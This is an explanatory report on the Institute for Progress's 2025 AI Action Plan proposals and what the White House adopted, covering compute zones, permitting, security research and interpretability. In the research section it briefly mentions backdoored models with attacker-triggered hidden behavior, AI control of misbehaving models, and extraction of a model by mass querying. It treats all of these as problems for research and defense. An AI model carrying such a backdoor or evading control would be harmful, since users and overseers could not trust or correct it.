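# The Institute for Progress's 2025 proposals for the US AI Action Plan

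## The Institute for Progress, its twelve recommendations and the White House plan

In March 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, D.C., sent the White House twelve recommendations on artificial intelligence. President Trump had ordered an AI Action Plan, a strategy for keeping the United States ahead in AI, and his staff had asked the public what it should contain. The recommendations covered data centers and their power supply, openly published AI models, security research, government testing of models, immigration and chip exports. The White House published the plan on July 23, 2025, under the title *Winning the Race*. The official edition, *America's AI action plan* (White House, 2025), has 24 pages and recommends about a hundred actions to federal agencies, several of them close to what IFP had asked for.

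### IFP and its funders

In its filing, the Institute for Progress (2025) describes itself as non-partisan and focused on innovation policy. Its staff work on how science is organized and funded, high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure, and emerging technology, including AI. On its *Team* page, the organization says it judges itself by "counterfactual policy impact", meaning policy changes that would not have happened without it, which is a demanding standard and hard to check.

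IFP filed the submission in its own name. Tim Fist, its director of emerging technology policy, is the person most closely tied to its AI proposals. He often writes with Arnab Datta, the director of infrastructure policy, or with Saif Khan, a technology fellow. Fist, Khan and colleagues have since put forward a longer list in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. For details on immigration, the submission refers readers to a separate comment by Matthias Oschinski and others.

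IFP gets its money from foundations. It names the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation, and says it takes nothing from corporations or foreign governments. That would rule out gifts from the AI developers and chipmakers whose business its proposals affect. Open Philanthropy (2023) recommended three grants worth $9,341,660 over three years. They were for general support, so IFP could spend them on any of its subjects, as it says it can with the vast majority of its funding.

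### The call for ideas

Trump signed the order behind the Action Plan on January 23, 2025, three days into his second term. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It gave the president's assistant for science and technology, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser 180 days to send him a plan to achieve this. It also told them to review everything agencies had done under President Biden's October 2023 AI order, which Trump had revoked on his first day, and to find anything that conflicted with the new policy.

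The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the drafting of the Action Plan. On February 6 the government invited suggestions from the public. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), issued on OSTP's behalf, set a March 15 deadline and a fifteen-page limit, and encouraged respondents to propose concrete actions. It listed about twenty topics, from chips and energy to export controls. Immigration was not on the list, but respondents could go beyond it, and IFP did. In the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), OSTP's principal deputy director, Lynne Parker, said the administration looked forward to "incorporating the public's comments and innovative ideas". Every response had to include a sentence allowing the government to reuse its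 contents "without attribution".

The public sent 10,068 responses. The Institute for Progress' *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) describes a searchable database of 4,784 recommendations that IFP used AI to extract from them. Individuals wrote about 93 percent of the responses. Over 90 percent of those were very short, negative in tone and without policy substance, and about 95 percent concerned AI and copyright. IFP picked out 721 responses from organizations as the most likely to contain real policy ideas. IFP's own proposals therefore competed mainly with about 700 documents for the drafters' attention.

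### What IFP asked for

Several of the recommendations depend on the term "model weights", which IFP uses without explaining. Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. A developer who publishes its weights has released an open model (IFP writes "open-source"), which anyone can download, run and modify. A spy who copies unpublished weights can also run and modify the model. IFP wanted the government to help keep models secret and well guarded if they had strong capabilities for attack, in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, and to support a thriving supply of open models otherwise.

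The Institute for Progress numbers its recommendations from 1 to 12 in the web version of its submission, and the table uses the same numbers. The filed version has the same proposals but restarts the numbering in each section.

| No. | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Create special compute zones, where the government speeds the building of AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts in return for security commitments |
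| 2 | Offer prizes for American open models, especially reliable ones and ones for new scientific uses |
| 3 | Host American open models free or at a discount on the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power |
| 4 | Launch a "grand challenge" in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer |
| 5 | Invest in chips and servers that resist tampering and do not leak data |
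| 6 | Fund AI tools for formal verification, which proves mathematically that software has no bugs |
| 7 | Build a pilot military data center that can withstand routine attacks by the most capable state hackers |
| 8 | Point the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, at national security risks |
| 9 | Change visa and green-card practice to attract and keep foreign AI talent |
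| 10 | Make export controls conditional, with exemptions for chips that have features against smuggling or misuse |
| 11 | Restrict exports of chips suited to running trained models, such as Nvidia's H20 |
| 12 | Give more money and staff to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls |

Much of the submission summarized work IFP had already published. Three of its six sections open by referring to longer IFP papers on data centers, research funding and immigration. The main one is *Compute in America*, a three-part series that IFP lists among Fist's publications from June 2024 to February 2025. According to IFP's overview, Brian Potter wrote the first part, on the engineering of AI data centers and their electricity demand. Fist and Datta wrote the second, on the trends shaping future demand. The third part turned to policy and proposed the special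 compute zones that became Recommendation 1. It came out about six weeks before the deadline for comments, so a White House drafter could easily have seen the idea there first.

### The Action Plan and its legal force

The Action Plan has three official authors: Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was also acting as national security adviser. Dean Ball, who spent four months at OSTP as a senior policy adviser, did most of the writing. He described the work in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview with an IFP employee.

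The document has three parts, which it calls pillars. Each consists of a series of objectives, and under each objective come a short explanation and a handful of actions for particular agencies. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, summarized them when the Plan came out:

- *Accelerate AI Innovation* is the longest pillar. It covers deregulation, open models, the use of AI in government and industry, and research into interpretability.
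- *Build American AI Infrastructure* deals with permits for data centers, the power grid, chip factories, and high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies.
- *Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security* combines the sale of American AI to allies with tighter enforcement of export controls. It also gives the government's testing of advanced models to the AI Safety Institute under its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

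IFP's subjects turn up in all three, apart from immigration, on which the Plan is silent.

The Plan's recommendations are not binding. Ball called it a "should" document with no "shalls" in it, and in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan* he pointed out that the president never signed it. OSTP controls no agency's budget and cannot give agencies orders, so the Plan works only as far as agency leaders want to carry it out or the White House keeps pressing them. On the day of its release Ball wrote, in Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, that the Plan listed steps agencies could take over the next one to three years with the money and legal powers they already had. This matters when comparing the Plan with IFP's list, because a proposal that needs Congress, such as a larger budget for BIS, fitted the format badly whatever the drafters thought of it.

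Trump signed three executive orders the same day, which use the word "shall" and are binding on agencies. Executive Order 14318 speeds up federal permits for data centers. Another set up a program to promote exports of American AI technology, and the third, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, concerns ideological bias in the models that agencies buy.

### How to tell what the government took from IFP

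The simplest way to test whether the White House took up the proposals is to compare each one with the text of the Action Plan. A proposal counts as adopted if the Plan recommends essentially the same action, partly adopted if the Plan shares its aim but leaves out something the proposal needed in order to work, and absent if the Plan has nothing that corresponds to it. This test measures only whether the two documents agree, which they could do for reasons other than the Institute's influence.

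The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), another Washington think tank, also proposed "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of 5 gigawatts or more in *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025), which it filed one day before IFP's submission. IFP wanted an "AI Infrastructure Czar" and FAI a "Data Center Czar". Both would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government give its priorities priority access to scarce equipment, and both cite the same national security exemption in the Endangered Species Act. FAI also wanted controls on the H20 and a study of ways to verify where an exported chip is.

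The two did not reach this conclusion independently. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *America's Techno-Industrial Crossroads* introduces a joint collection of policy proposals from IFP, FAI and two other groups. The collection's chapter on the zones, *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, opens with almost the same sentences as IFP's submission, and the Washington Examiner's review, *A Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook for the US*, credits the proposal to Fist. Zachary Graves, an FAI staff member, sits on IFP's board. Ball was an FAI fellow before he entered the White House and returned to FAI afterward, until he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he was moving to OpenAI. An idea from Fist could have reached the Action Plan by several routes, including the formal submission.

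The Institute for Security and Technology, another respondent, wrote in its *IST Statement on President Trump’s AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025) that it was "heartened" to find many of the issues it had raised reflected in the new executive orders.

IFP's recommendations were among many on the same topics. Its own database assigns 1,129 recommendations to infrastructure, 662 to talent and education, 194 to export controls and 156 to open models. These figures are only a rough guide, because one recommendation can fall under several topics and IFP's published summary does not count how many respondents wanted any particular measure. But the summary describes the recurring requests within each topic, and these include most of IFP's list: federal land for data centers, lighter environmental review, research on interpretability, controls on the H20, chips that can report their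 location, more money for BIS, and easier immigration for AI specialists. Even conditional export controls and tying cheap energy for data centers to security requirements recur. Prizes for open models and formally verified software do not, so a match between IFP's proposals and the White House plan on either of those would be better evidence of IFP's influence than a match on federal land.

The drafters' own statements help a little. Ball called the public comments "essential" on release day, when praise was to be expected, but he was more specific in the Statecraft interview. He said there that a small share of the comments had been extremely useful, and he singled out detailed ones about power for data centers, without saying who wrote them. He also said that he had done most of the research behind the Plan before he joined the White House. By late April, some six weeks after the comment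 deadline, the draft was about three-quarters of the way to its final form. Over the following months agencies reviewed the passages that concerned them, so some of the wording is theirs.

Ball mentioned one IFP proposal by name, Fist's plan to offer federal land in exchange for cybersecurity guarantees. He was "more okay with" it than with other versions, but he was glad the administration had played down federal land. His remark shows that the man writing the Plan knew of the idea but did not give it the weight IFP wanted. No comparable remark is on record for the other eleven recommendations.

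Whether agencies then did what the Plan recommends is a separate matter. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by a Washington research institute, counts 103 recommendations in the Plan and gives their status as of August 27, 2026:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

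"Completed" means only that an agency has produced a public administrative output. Most of the evidence behind the whole count consists of outputs such as guidance, requests for information, calls for bids and site selections. The auditors found no finished data centers, no delivered megawatts and no measurable cut in permitting times that they could trace to the Plan. They attribute much of this to how hard it has become to build anything large in the United States. Some work on the 33 recommendations that nobody outside the government can verify may be happening out of public view.

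## Special compute zones, with faster permits in return for stronger security

IFP's first recommendation was to create special compute zones, where the federal government would speed up permits for AI companies, prioritize their orders for scarce equipment and help finance new power plants. In return, the companies would have to protect their models well enough to stop hackers working for a foreign state. The zones were for clusters (groups of computers linked to work on one task) that draw at least 5 gigawatts (GW), as much as several nuclear power plants produce. That was about 50 times the size of the largest cluster that existed when IFP set out the idea in the third part of *Compute in America*.

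### Why companies underinvest in security

A developer whose model weights are stolen loses part of a very expensive investment, so it already has some reason to guard them. IFP thinks that reason is too weak, because if a foreign military steals a model, most of the harm falls on people other than the developer. Competition weakens it further. Defending against state hackers is expensive, and a developer that pays for it while its rivals do not risks falling behind, so none wants to go first, even if all would prefer that every developer were well guarded. IFP calls this a "clear market failure". Its main evidence comes from RAND, a research organization that compared developers' practices in 2024 with what it would take to stop sophisticated attackers, and concluded that developers would have to invest far more than they were on course to.

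IFP proposed offering companies federal help, such as faster permits, in return for stronger security. A security rule that applied to every developer would put none of them at a competitive disadvantage, but it would probably take an act of Congress, and IFP limited its proposals to what the executive branch could do alone. The deal binds only the companies that accept it. A developer that builds on private land and finds its own electricity therefore keeps its cost advantage over a rival inside a zone, unless the federal help is worth more than the rival spends on security.

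It is also unclear what security requirements the companies would have had to meet. The submission lists four existing standards to adapt, including the top level of the Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors and the "high impact" level for cloud services that the government buys. IFP concedes that even together these would not protect against the most sophisticated attackers. It wanted agencies to fill the gap by having intelligence officers advise on threats, staging test attacks on the data centers, running background checks on staff, and tracking chip shipments. The pilot military data center in Recommendation 7 would have shown what a complete standard looks like, but the zones would have had to start before it was ready.

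### The price of waiting for power

IFP chose electricity as the incentive for stronger security after comparing its cost with the capital cost of a data center. Building a data center around the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over a chip's typical four-year life. For electricity, IFP starts from the chip's peak draw of 700 watts, assumes 80 percent utilization, and multiplies by 1.25 for cooling and other overheads. The two adjustments cancel out, so average use is 700 watts, or 6,132 kilowatt-hours a year. At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $552, about 5 percent of the annual capital cost.

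Paying double for electricity would therefore raise a company's yearly costs by less than 5 percent. If the chip sits idle for a month waiting for power, the company wastes about $940 of its investment, enough to buy the chip's electricity for a year and a half. Companies will therefore pay heavily to get power quickly, which was hard to do in early 2025. A new transmission line took ten years on average, and GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030.

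The sum also implies a problem for IFP's plan, because a company willing to pay heavily for early power can put turbines on its own site without taking on any security duties.

IFP expected natural gas to supply most of the power at first, with small nuclear reactors and enhanced geothermal plants to follow. Enhanced geothermal means fracturing hot rock and pumping water through it. In IFP's example, a group of three wells, one to send cold water down and two to bring hot water up, yields about 10 megawatts (MW). A 5-gigawatt cluster would need 500 groups, or 1,500 wells. Oil and gas companies drilled far more wells than that in each of the major American shale regions over five years, and about 61 percent of their workers have skills that transfer directly. The drilling therefore looks feasible, but it is less clear that the wells would produce enough power, since Project Red, the pilot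 plant that IFP cites, produced 3.5 MW.

Banks are wary of lending on that kind of record, and a customer's promise to buy the power may not reassure them. NuScale, a company developing small reactors, had such a promise from a group of utilities in Utah. After materials prices and interest rates rose, NuScale asked for a price about 50 percent higher and a commitment to buy 80 percent of the output instead of 26 percent, and the utilities withdrew. IFP wanted federal loans to absorb some of this risk.

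### The legal tools

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to study the environmental effects of "major federal actions" before they go ahead. Leasing federal land to a developer normally counts as one, and a federal loan can too. A data center built on private land with private money may avoid NEPA altogether. By using federal land and loans, the zones would have created much of the paperwork that IFP wanted to avoid, and many of its legal tools are meant to remove it.

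IFP's case is strongest for categorical exclusions, which are classes of action that an agency has found to need no detailed review. IFP cites a government audit that found a full environmental impact statement took 4.6 years on average in 2012; the Energy Department typically processed an exclusion in a day or two. Since 2023, agencies have been able to adopt one another's exclusions. IFP wanted them for design work, site studies, buying materials, and building on land already disturbed by earlier use. Its best example is nuclear reactors, whose developers may have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on design and licensing before a federal loan pays out. The loan can't pay out until the environmental review is finished, and the review in effect can't finish until the nuclear regulator acts. Exclusions for the early stages, which are easy to defend because drawing up a design harms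 no habitat, could allow the loan to pay out in installments.

IFP also proposed using two parts of the Defense Production Act. Title I covers priority orders, and IFP would have used it for turbines, transformers and even the special steel inside transformers. That power is broad, but it only changes who gets supplied first, so if an AI company gets its turbine sooner, a utility somewhere gets one later. Title III allows loans, and IFP would have attached the security duties to those. The CHIPS and Science Act is a good precedent for such conditions. Chipmakers that took money under it had to show how they would protect their manufacturing secrets, and the Commerce Department could take the money back.

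The remaining tools are harder to justify. NEPA's emergency provision let an agency work out a substitute for the normal review with the White House Council on Environmental Quality, as the Defense Department did in the 1990 Gulf crisis, but a building program that lasts years does not easily count as an emergency. A second provision let agencies keep reviews of classified projects from the public, which IFP noted would make it harder for opponents to sue. That provision suits a secret military site better than a commercial one that its owner has announced to investors. The Endangered Species Act allows an exemption if the secretary of defense finds it necessary for national security. But IFP proposed the zones because training clusters can go wherever there is power, so it is hard to argue that a cluster has to be built on one particular habitat.

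Two of these tools were already being withdrawn when IFP filed. On February 25, 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality published a rule, effective April 11, withdrawing its NEPA regulations, including the emergency and secrecy provisions that the submission cites. NEPA itself still applies, and each agency now follows its own procedures, which can still include emergency provisions. In April 2025, for example, the Interior Department adopted emergency procedures under which it aims to finish a full environmental impact statement for an energy project in about 28 days.

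In May 2025, the Supreme Court gave developers much of the legal protection IFP had been looking for. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway in Utah, the justices told lower courts to defer substantially to agencies on what a NEPA review should cover, and ruled that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects upstream or downstream. They also said that a flaw in a review does not necessarily require a court to cancel the approval. IFP had hoped to limit lawsuits with a 1981 case about nuclear weapons storage in Hawaii, which was decided on grounds of military secrecy. The new ruling covers ordinary commercial projects without any need to invoke national security.

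IFP's boldest legal idea rests on a phrase in the Defense Production Act that allows Title III lending "without regard to the limitations of existing law". The submission leaves the phrase out, but in the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, Fist proposed using it to waive NEPA for high-priority facilities. *Compute in America* goes further, suggesting it might also override state environmental rules and local zoning. The same passage concedes that the power has limits, and that projects under the Act have gone through NEPA review until now. The phrase can just as naturally mean limits on how the government lends, which would not exempt a borrower from local zoning. Courts also tend to require clearer language from Congress before letting a federal program displace state law. A company that relied on the broader reading would invite the kind of lawsuit the zones were supposed to prevent.

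### What the White House kept

The Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends creating new categorical exclusions for data centers, sharing exclusions between agencies, and using federal land. It also recommends extending FAST-41, a 2015 scheme that puts large projects on a public timetable for their permits, to all eligible data centers. It does not include special compute zones or an infrastructure czar. The heading on permits includes the phrase "while Guaranteeing Security", but this refers to keeping foreign adversaries' equipment out of American data centers and the power and telecom networks that serve them. To address theft, the Plan recommends that agencies work with developers to protect their technology, but it doesn't require either to do so. It reserves high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies.

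Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), signed the same day, gave agencies instructions for the permitting half. A data center project qualifies for help if it adds more than 100 MW of demand (a fiftieth of IFP's minimum), has $500 million in committed investment, plays a role in protecting national security, or is designated by one of four cabinet secretaries. The order directs the Commerce Department to launch financial support, which could include loans, grants and agreements to buy a project's output. It goes further than IFP by presuming that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA at all. It does not use the Defense Production Act. For endangered species, it has agencies consult once on common types of construction over the next ten years, which is milder than an exemption.

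The order also revoked Executive Order 14141, which President Biden had signed six days before he left office. IFP criticized the Biden order for doing too little about permits and equipment shortages, requiring clean power, and setting security requirements that were too weak. The Trump administration dealt with permits and dropped the clean power rule, but it removed the security requirements instead of strengthening them.

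| | IFP's zones | Executive Order 14141 (Biden) | Executive Order 14318 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | At least 5 GW | Large enough to train a model near the state of the art | More than 100 MW, or another qualifying route |
| Power | Any source, with gas in the near term | New clean power, matched to use hour by hour | Gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other sources that can run on demand |
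| Protection of model weights | Required | Required on leased federal sites | No requirement |

The Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) shows how much went. The Biden order told the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each and lease them to AI companies. Bidders had to submit a security plan, and the departments had to weigh it when choosing winners. The leases were then to include these terms, as far as the departments judged them consistent with national security or the public interest:

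- The company follows government standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, which explicitly cover model weights.
- It signs an agreement with the AI Safety Institute for joint research and testing of models built or run at the site.
- It reports who is investing in the site and in the models, and limits the involvement of anyone the government considers a security risk.
- It takes part in regular assessments of what its models mean for national security, and sells the government access on terms no worse than the market's.

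A separate clause ordered the Defense Department to write rules within a year for protecting the computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for violations. It also ordered the Energy Department to impose much the same rules on its own sites.

None of this ever bound a company, because the standards still had to be chosen and the first solicitation for a federal site came out when the order was no longer in force. But the order was an early version of the exchange IFP proposed, with the security duties written into the lease. IFP had asked Trump for a tougher version. By the test set out earlier, Recommendation 1 counts as partly adopted, because the government took up the faster permits without the security duties. Executive Order 14318 also weakened the government's future bargaining position, since companies that already get faster permits without promising anything have less reason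 to accept security duties.

### The federal sites

The Energy Department could still have put security terms into its own leases. It identified 16 possible sites in April 2025 and later picked four to offer to developers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It opened bidding for the Idaho site on September 8, 2025 (*Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, 2025).

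According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, the Department of Energy made about 100,000 acres available in Idaho, set no minimum size, and said it would apply categorical exclusions liberally. It would not share its electricity network, water rights or a fiber connection, so developers had to find their own. The offer fell far short of a zone where the government helps to solve the power problem.

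The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) offers about 245 acres at Oak Ridge. Its aims include "secure and scalable infrastructure", and it has separate sections on banned foreign entities, foreign connections, and a review of technology and economic security. These sections bring back something like the Biden order's concern with investors. The department judges bids under headings for the project description, the project plan, the return to the government, the bidder's organization and record, and the bidder's finances. The request has no heading for security measures, which the Biden order had made a separate selection criterion, or for the testing agreement and the standards for model weights, which the order had required in leases.

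Progress has been slow for an industry in which delays of a few months matter. Proposals for Savannah River were due in early December 2025. On July 20, 2026, NNSA, the Energy Department agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease there (NNSA 2026). The plan is a 1 GW data center with about 2 GW of its own generation, starting with gas and moving to nuclear. Amentum does not have a lease yet, and any agreement still needs permits and "safety and security evaluations". A month later, the Wilson Center audited the Action Plan and could not trace any delivered megawatts to it.

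Private developers moved faster, although they too are well short of IFP's 5 GW. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that the largest data center operating in September 2026 was xAI's Colossus 2, with 946 MW of computing equipment. The comparison is a little unfair, since IFP expected a 5 GW cluster to span several data centers. Still, Colossus 2 is roughly nine times the size of the biggest clusters of early 2025, and xAI built it in and around Memphis without a special compute zone. That counts against the idea that companies need the federal government's help badly enough to accept its security rules, at least below a gigawatt, though finding power for five times as much may be harder.

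### Environmental and local objections

The main environmental objection is that exclusions and emergency procedures let polluting projects through unexamined. IFP replies that NEPA only makes agencies study environmental harm and does not forbid it, and that a project with a categorical exclusion still has to obey the Clean Water Act and satisfy the nuclear regulator. This is a fair defense of exclusions, but it does not cover the endangered-species exemption or the "without regard" reading, which would set aside the protections themselves. The reply has also become weaker because it relies on other environmental laws, and Executive Order 14318 has since told the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up permits by changing rules under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and others.

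In response to climate concerns, IFP accepts that gas will dominate at first but argues that AI companies' money can make geothermal and nuclear power cheaper for everyone later. It thinks requiring clean power from the start, as Biden did, would push data centers to countries with fewer scruples, such as the Gulf states. But a gas plant takes up to 20 years to pay for itself. IFP sees that as a risk for investors, who may find cheaper power elsewhere before then, but the concern for people living nearby is that the plant will keep running.

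IFP has much less to say to those neighbors. It treats local resistance mainly as a cause of delay, and recommends federal land partly because "local control is limited" there. It is right about the law. Oak Ridge's site is exempt from local zoning without any creative reading of the Defense Production Act, although the Energy Department promises to coordinate with local governments. But federal ownership doesn't remove every obstacle. In Idaho, developers have to buy water rights on the open market and either connect to a utility or build their own plant.

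Hostility to data centers has since influenced local elections. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained of higher utility bills, water use and dirty air. The Biden order had addressed the first two by requiring bidders for federal sites to explain how they would avoid raising other customers' electricity and water costs. At Savannah River, NNSA says that on-site generation will keep the cost off other customers' bills.

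If more towns turn developers away, federal land becomes more valuable to developers, and the government could ask for more in return for access, including the protection of model weights that IFP originally wanted.

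## Security research, model testing and visas for AI researchers

A developer that accepted strict security requirements in return for federal land would have struggled to meet them in 2025. The Institute for Progress pointed out that no AI training data center could yet withstand even routine attacks by the best state hackers, and that researchers understood little about how models reach their decisions. Recommendations 4 to 7 proposed federal research on these problems. Recommendation 8 was meant to give the government its own expert testers, and Recommendation 9 to bring in more of the foreign researchers American AI depends on.

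### The case for federal research money

IFP said companies around the world were already spending trillions of dollars on AI, but argued that taxpayers should add to that because companies pay for research they can sell. It said companies had made models far more capable without making them equally easy to understand or hard to attack. IFP's *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025), a June filing for a separate federal research plan, gives the example of Nvidia, which has strong reasons to make its chips fast and much weaker ones to make them hard to smuggle.

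The argument is stronger for proving that a water utility's old control software is sound than for interpretability research. Leading developers already pay for interpretability research because it helps them find faults in their own products. Hardly anyone earns money by checking the utility's software this way, and the public would suffer most if that software failed.

IFP wanted to pay for much of this work through prizes and advance market commitments, in which the government promises to buy a product if someone makes one that meets set criteria. With both, the government pays only for success and doesn't have to guess which method will work. IFP's examples include the Vesuvius Challenge, a competition that led to an open model for reading carbonized ancient scrolls from CT scans. But competitors have to cover their own costs until they win, which is easier for a rich company than for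 a university lab. A prize also needs a goal that judges can check.

Recommendation 2 would also have offered prizes for open models, to Americans who published highly reliable ones or ones for new scientific uses. Entrants for the reliability prize would have had to prove that their models contained no backdoors (hidden behavior that an attacker can trigger), although, according to the same document, nobody can reliably detect them. Recommendation 3 would have provided free or subsidized hosting on the National AI Research Resource to small developers whose models get too little use to cover the cost of running them. The Action Plan supports open models and a larger research resource, but includes neither the prizes nor the hosting.

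### Interpretability and the Human Genome Project

IFP proposed an interpretability initiative "comparable in ambition to the Human Genome Project". Researchers would map how models process information to produce particular abilities. That could help developers control models more precisely and find backdoors, and could also yield new science. The June filing mentions the Arc Institute, which uses interpretability on Evo 2, a biological model, to find mechanisms it learned from its training data.

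Interpretability researchers have no agreed basic unit to study, whereas researchers on the Human Genome Project knew from the start that they had to read a sequence of roughly three billion letters of DNA. Even so, that project took 13 years and cost about $3 billion. IFP partly acknowledges the problem, writing that the field doesn't agree on which methods will deliver results, and gives this as a reason to prefer prizes. To set goals for the research, IFP wanted defense and intelligence agencies to specify the tools they would like to have. It also suggested separate prizes for different techniques, such as tracing "circuits", the groups of components in a model that carry out a task together.

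A prize for finding a backdoor that the judges had planted would work better than one for explaining a whole network, because the judges would know the right answer. Tools that could only find backdoors would still be useful to the military, even if nobody ever completed a genome-style map of a network.

The Action Plan recommends a program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It covers interpretability, AI control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it misbehaves) and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail). The program now exists as AI Forge. A report by DARPA (2026) quotes the Plan's instruction and draws its research problems partly from a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies.

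DARPA's *AI Forge* describes a forum of universities, companies and agencies that will choose and fund university-led research, with a nonprofit handling the administration. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked for ideas. NSF announced that the forum would start in summer 2026. The forum's website, AI Forge, listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges, active projects or published results.

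The Plan partly adopted Recommendation 4, including its subject and IFP's suggestion of working through defense agencies. But AI Forge pays universities to attempt the work, while IFP wanted to reward whoever succeeded, and nothing in the Plan matches the scale of the Human Genome Project.

### Tamper-resistant chips and provably correct software

Someone with physical access to a server may be able to steal model weights that hackers couldn't reach over the internet, either by opening the machine and attacking the chip or by picking up the electromagnetic signals it gives off. Recommendation 5 called for research on chips and enclosures that resist both kinds of attack. It also aimed to extend confidential computing, which shields data from a machine's operator while the chip is processing it. Nvidia offered this for a whole rack of its latest chips, but IFP judged the technology not yet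 robust enough to protect an entire cluster.

IFP proposed dividing the work on tamper-resistant hardware among three sets of institutions. DARPA or a Pentagon chip program would run a prize for enclosures that don't slow the chips down. A publicly subsidized chip consortium would standardize fixes and share the patents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, would look for gaps in existing hardware standards. The Action Plan took up this recommendation only in part. It calls for standards for secure data centers and more use of location verification, but includes no research program for tamper-resistant hardware.

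Recommendation 6 dealt with software. Ordinary testing can find bugs but cannot show that none are left, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that a program behaves as intended for every possible input. But it takes a lot of labor. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took five years. IFP thought AI could cut this labor sharply, and cited DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a Chinese model that had more than doubled the previous success rate on benchmarks of mathematical proof. Later models have far surpassed it, so this part of IFP's case looks stronger now than it did in March 2025.

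IFP oversells the result when it calls verified code "bug-free". A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification can be wrong, and verification doesn't stop a hacker from logging in with a stolen password. Control software written decades ago may not have a formal specification at all. IFP's first funding target sensibly addressed this gap with datasets that link old code and its documentation to formal specifications and proofs, which could train AI systems to write the missing ones. IFP also wanted methods for adding proofs to existing systems without rebuilding them, and trials in defense and infrastructure.

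The Action Plan contains no such program. For infrastructure, it recommends AI defensive tools and better sharing of information about vulnerabilities, which is mostly the finding and patching that IFP hoped to move beyond. The Plan includes neither formal verification nor prizes for open models, the two proposals whose adoption would have been the best evidence of IFP's influence.

### A data center that can keep out state hackers

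On RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights, a site at Security Level 4 (SL-4) can withstand routine attacks by the most capable state hackers. IFP thought targeted investment could produce an SL-4 data center within a few years. Existing classified data centers are good at secrecy and access control, but they were not designed to make huge numbers of chips work together at full speed. Commercial AI data centers can do this but lack the protection. Recommendation 7 was for the Defense Department to build one site with both the speed and the protection, and learn from running it.

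In March, IFP described this pilot as a testbed that would also develop military applications. By June, IFP was calling it a "test range" where startups and academics could try out new security research. The June version would be more useful to the private developers whose models IFP wanted to protect, but it is hard to see how outside researchers would share a building with secret military work.

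The Action Plan sets a higher goal than IFP did. It says data centers handling the government's most sensitive data must resist attacks by "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", whereas IFP's goal, SL-4, covers only those actors' routine attacks. The Plan recommends writing new technical standards and making more use of classified computing, but here too it leaves out a step that IFP considered necessary, in this case a pilot. IFP wanted to build before writing a full standard because it thought nobody yet knew what one should contain.

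The first draft connected with those standards came out on July 27, 2026, a year after the Plan. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (NIST SP 800-239), Guo and Tomlinson (2026) compare AI data centers with the supercomputers for which NIST already has security guidance, and look for threats that the older guidance misses. The law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), highlights several of these threats, including attackers intercepting traffic between sites that train one model together, or querying a model on a massive scale to train a copy on its answers. The draft's remedies include confidential computing, constant checks on users and devices, and human approval before a model goes into service.

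The draft is a long way from an SL-4 standard. It covers only the computing environment, and leaves the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related project. Those are obvious ways in for a foreign intelligence service. NIST's guidelines also don't apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve, so the draft would not by itself bind the military and intelligence sites that the Plan was concerned with. Private companies don't have to follow it either, although Wiley Rein expects parts of the final version to appear in federal contracts, as earlier NIST guidance has.

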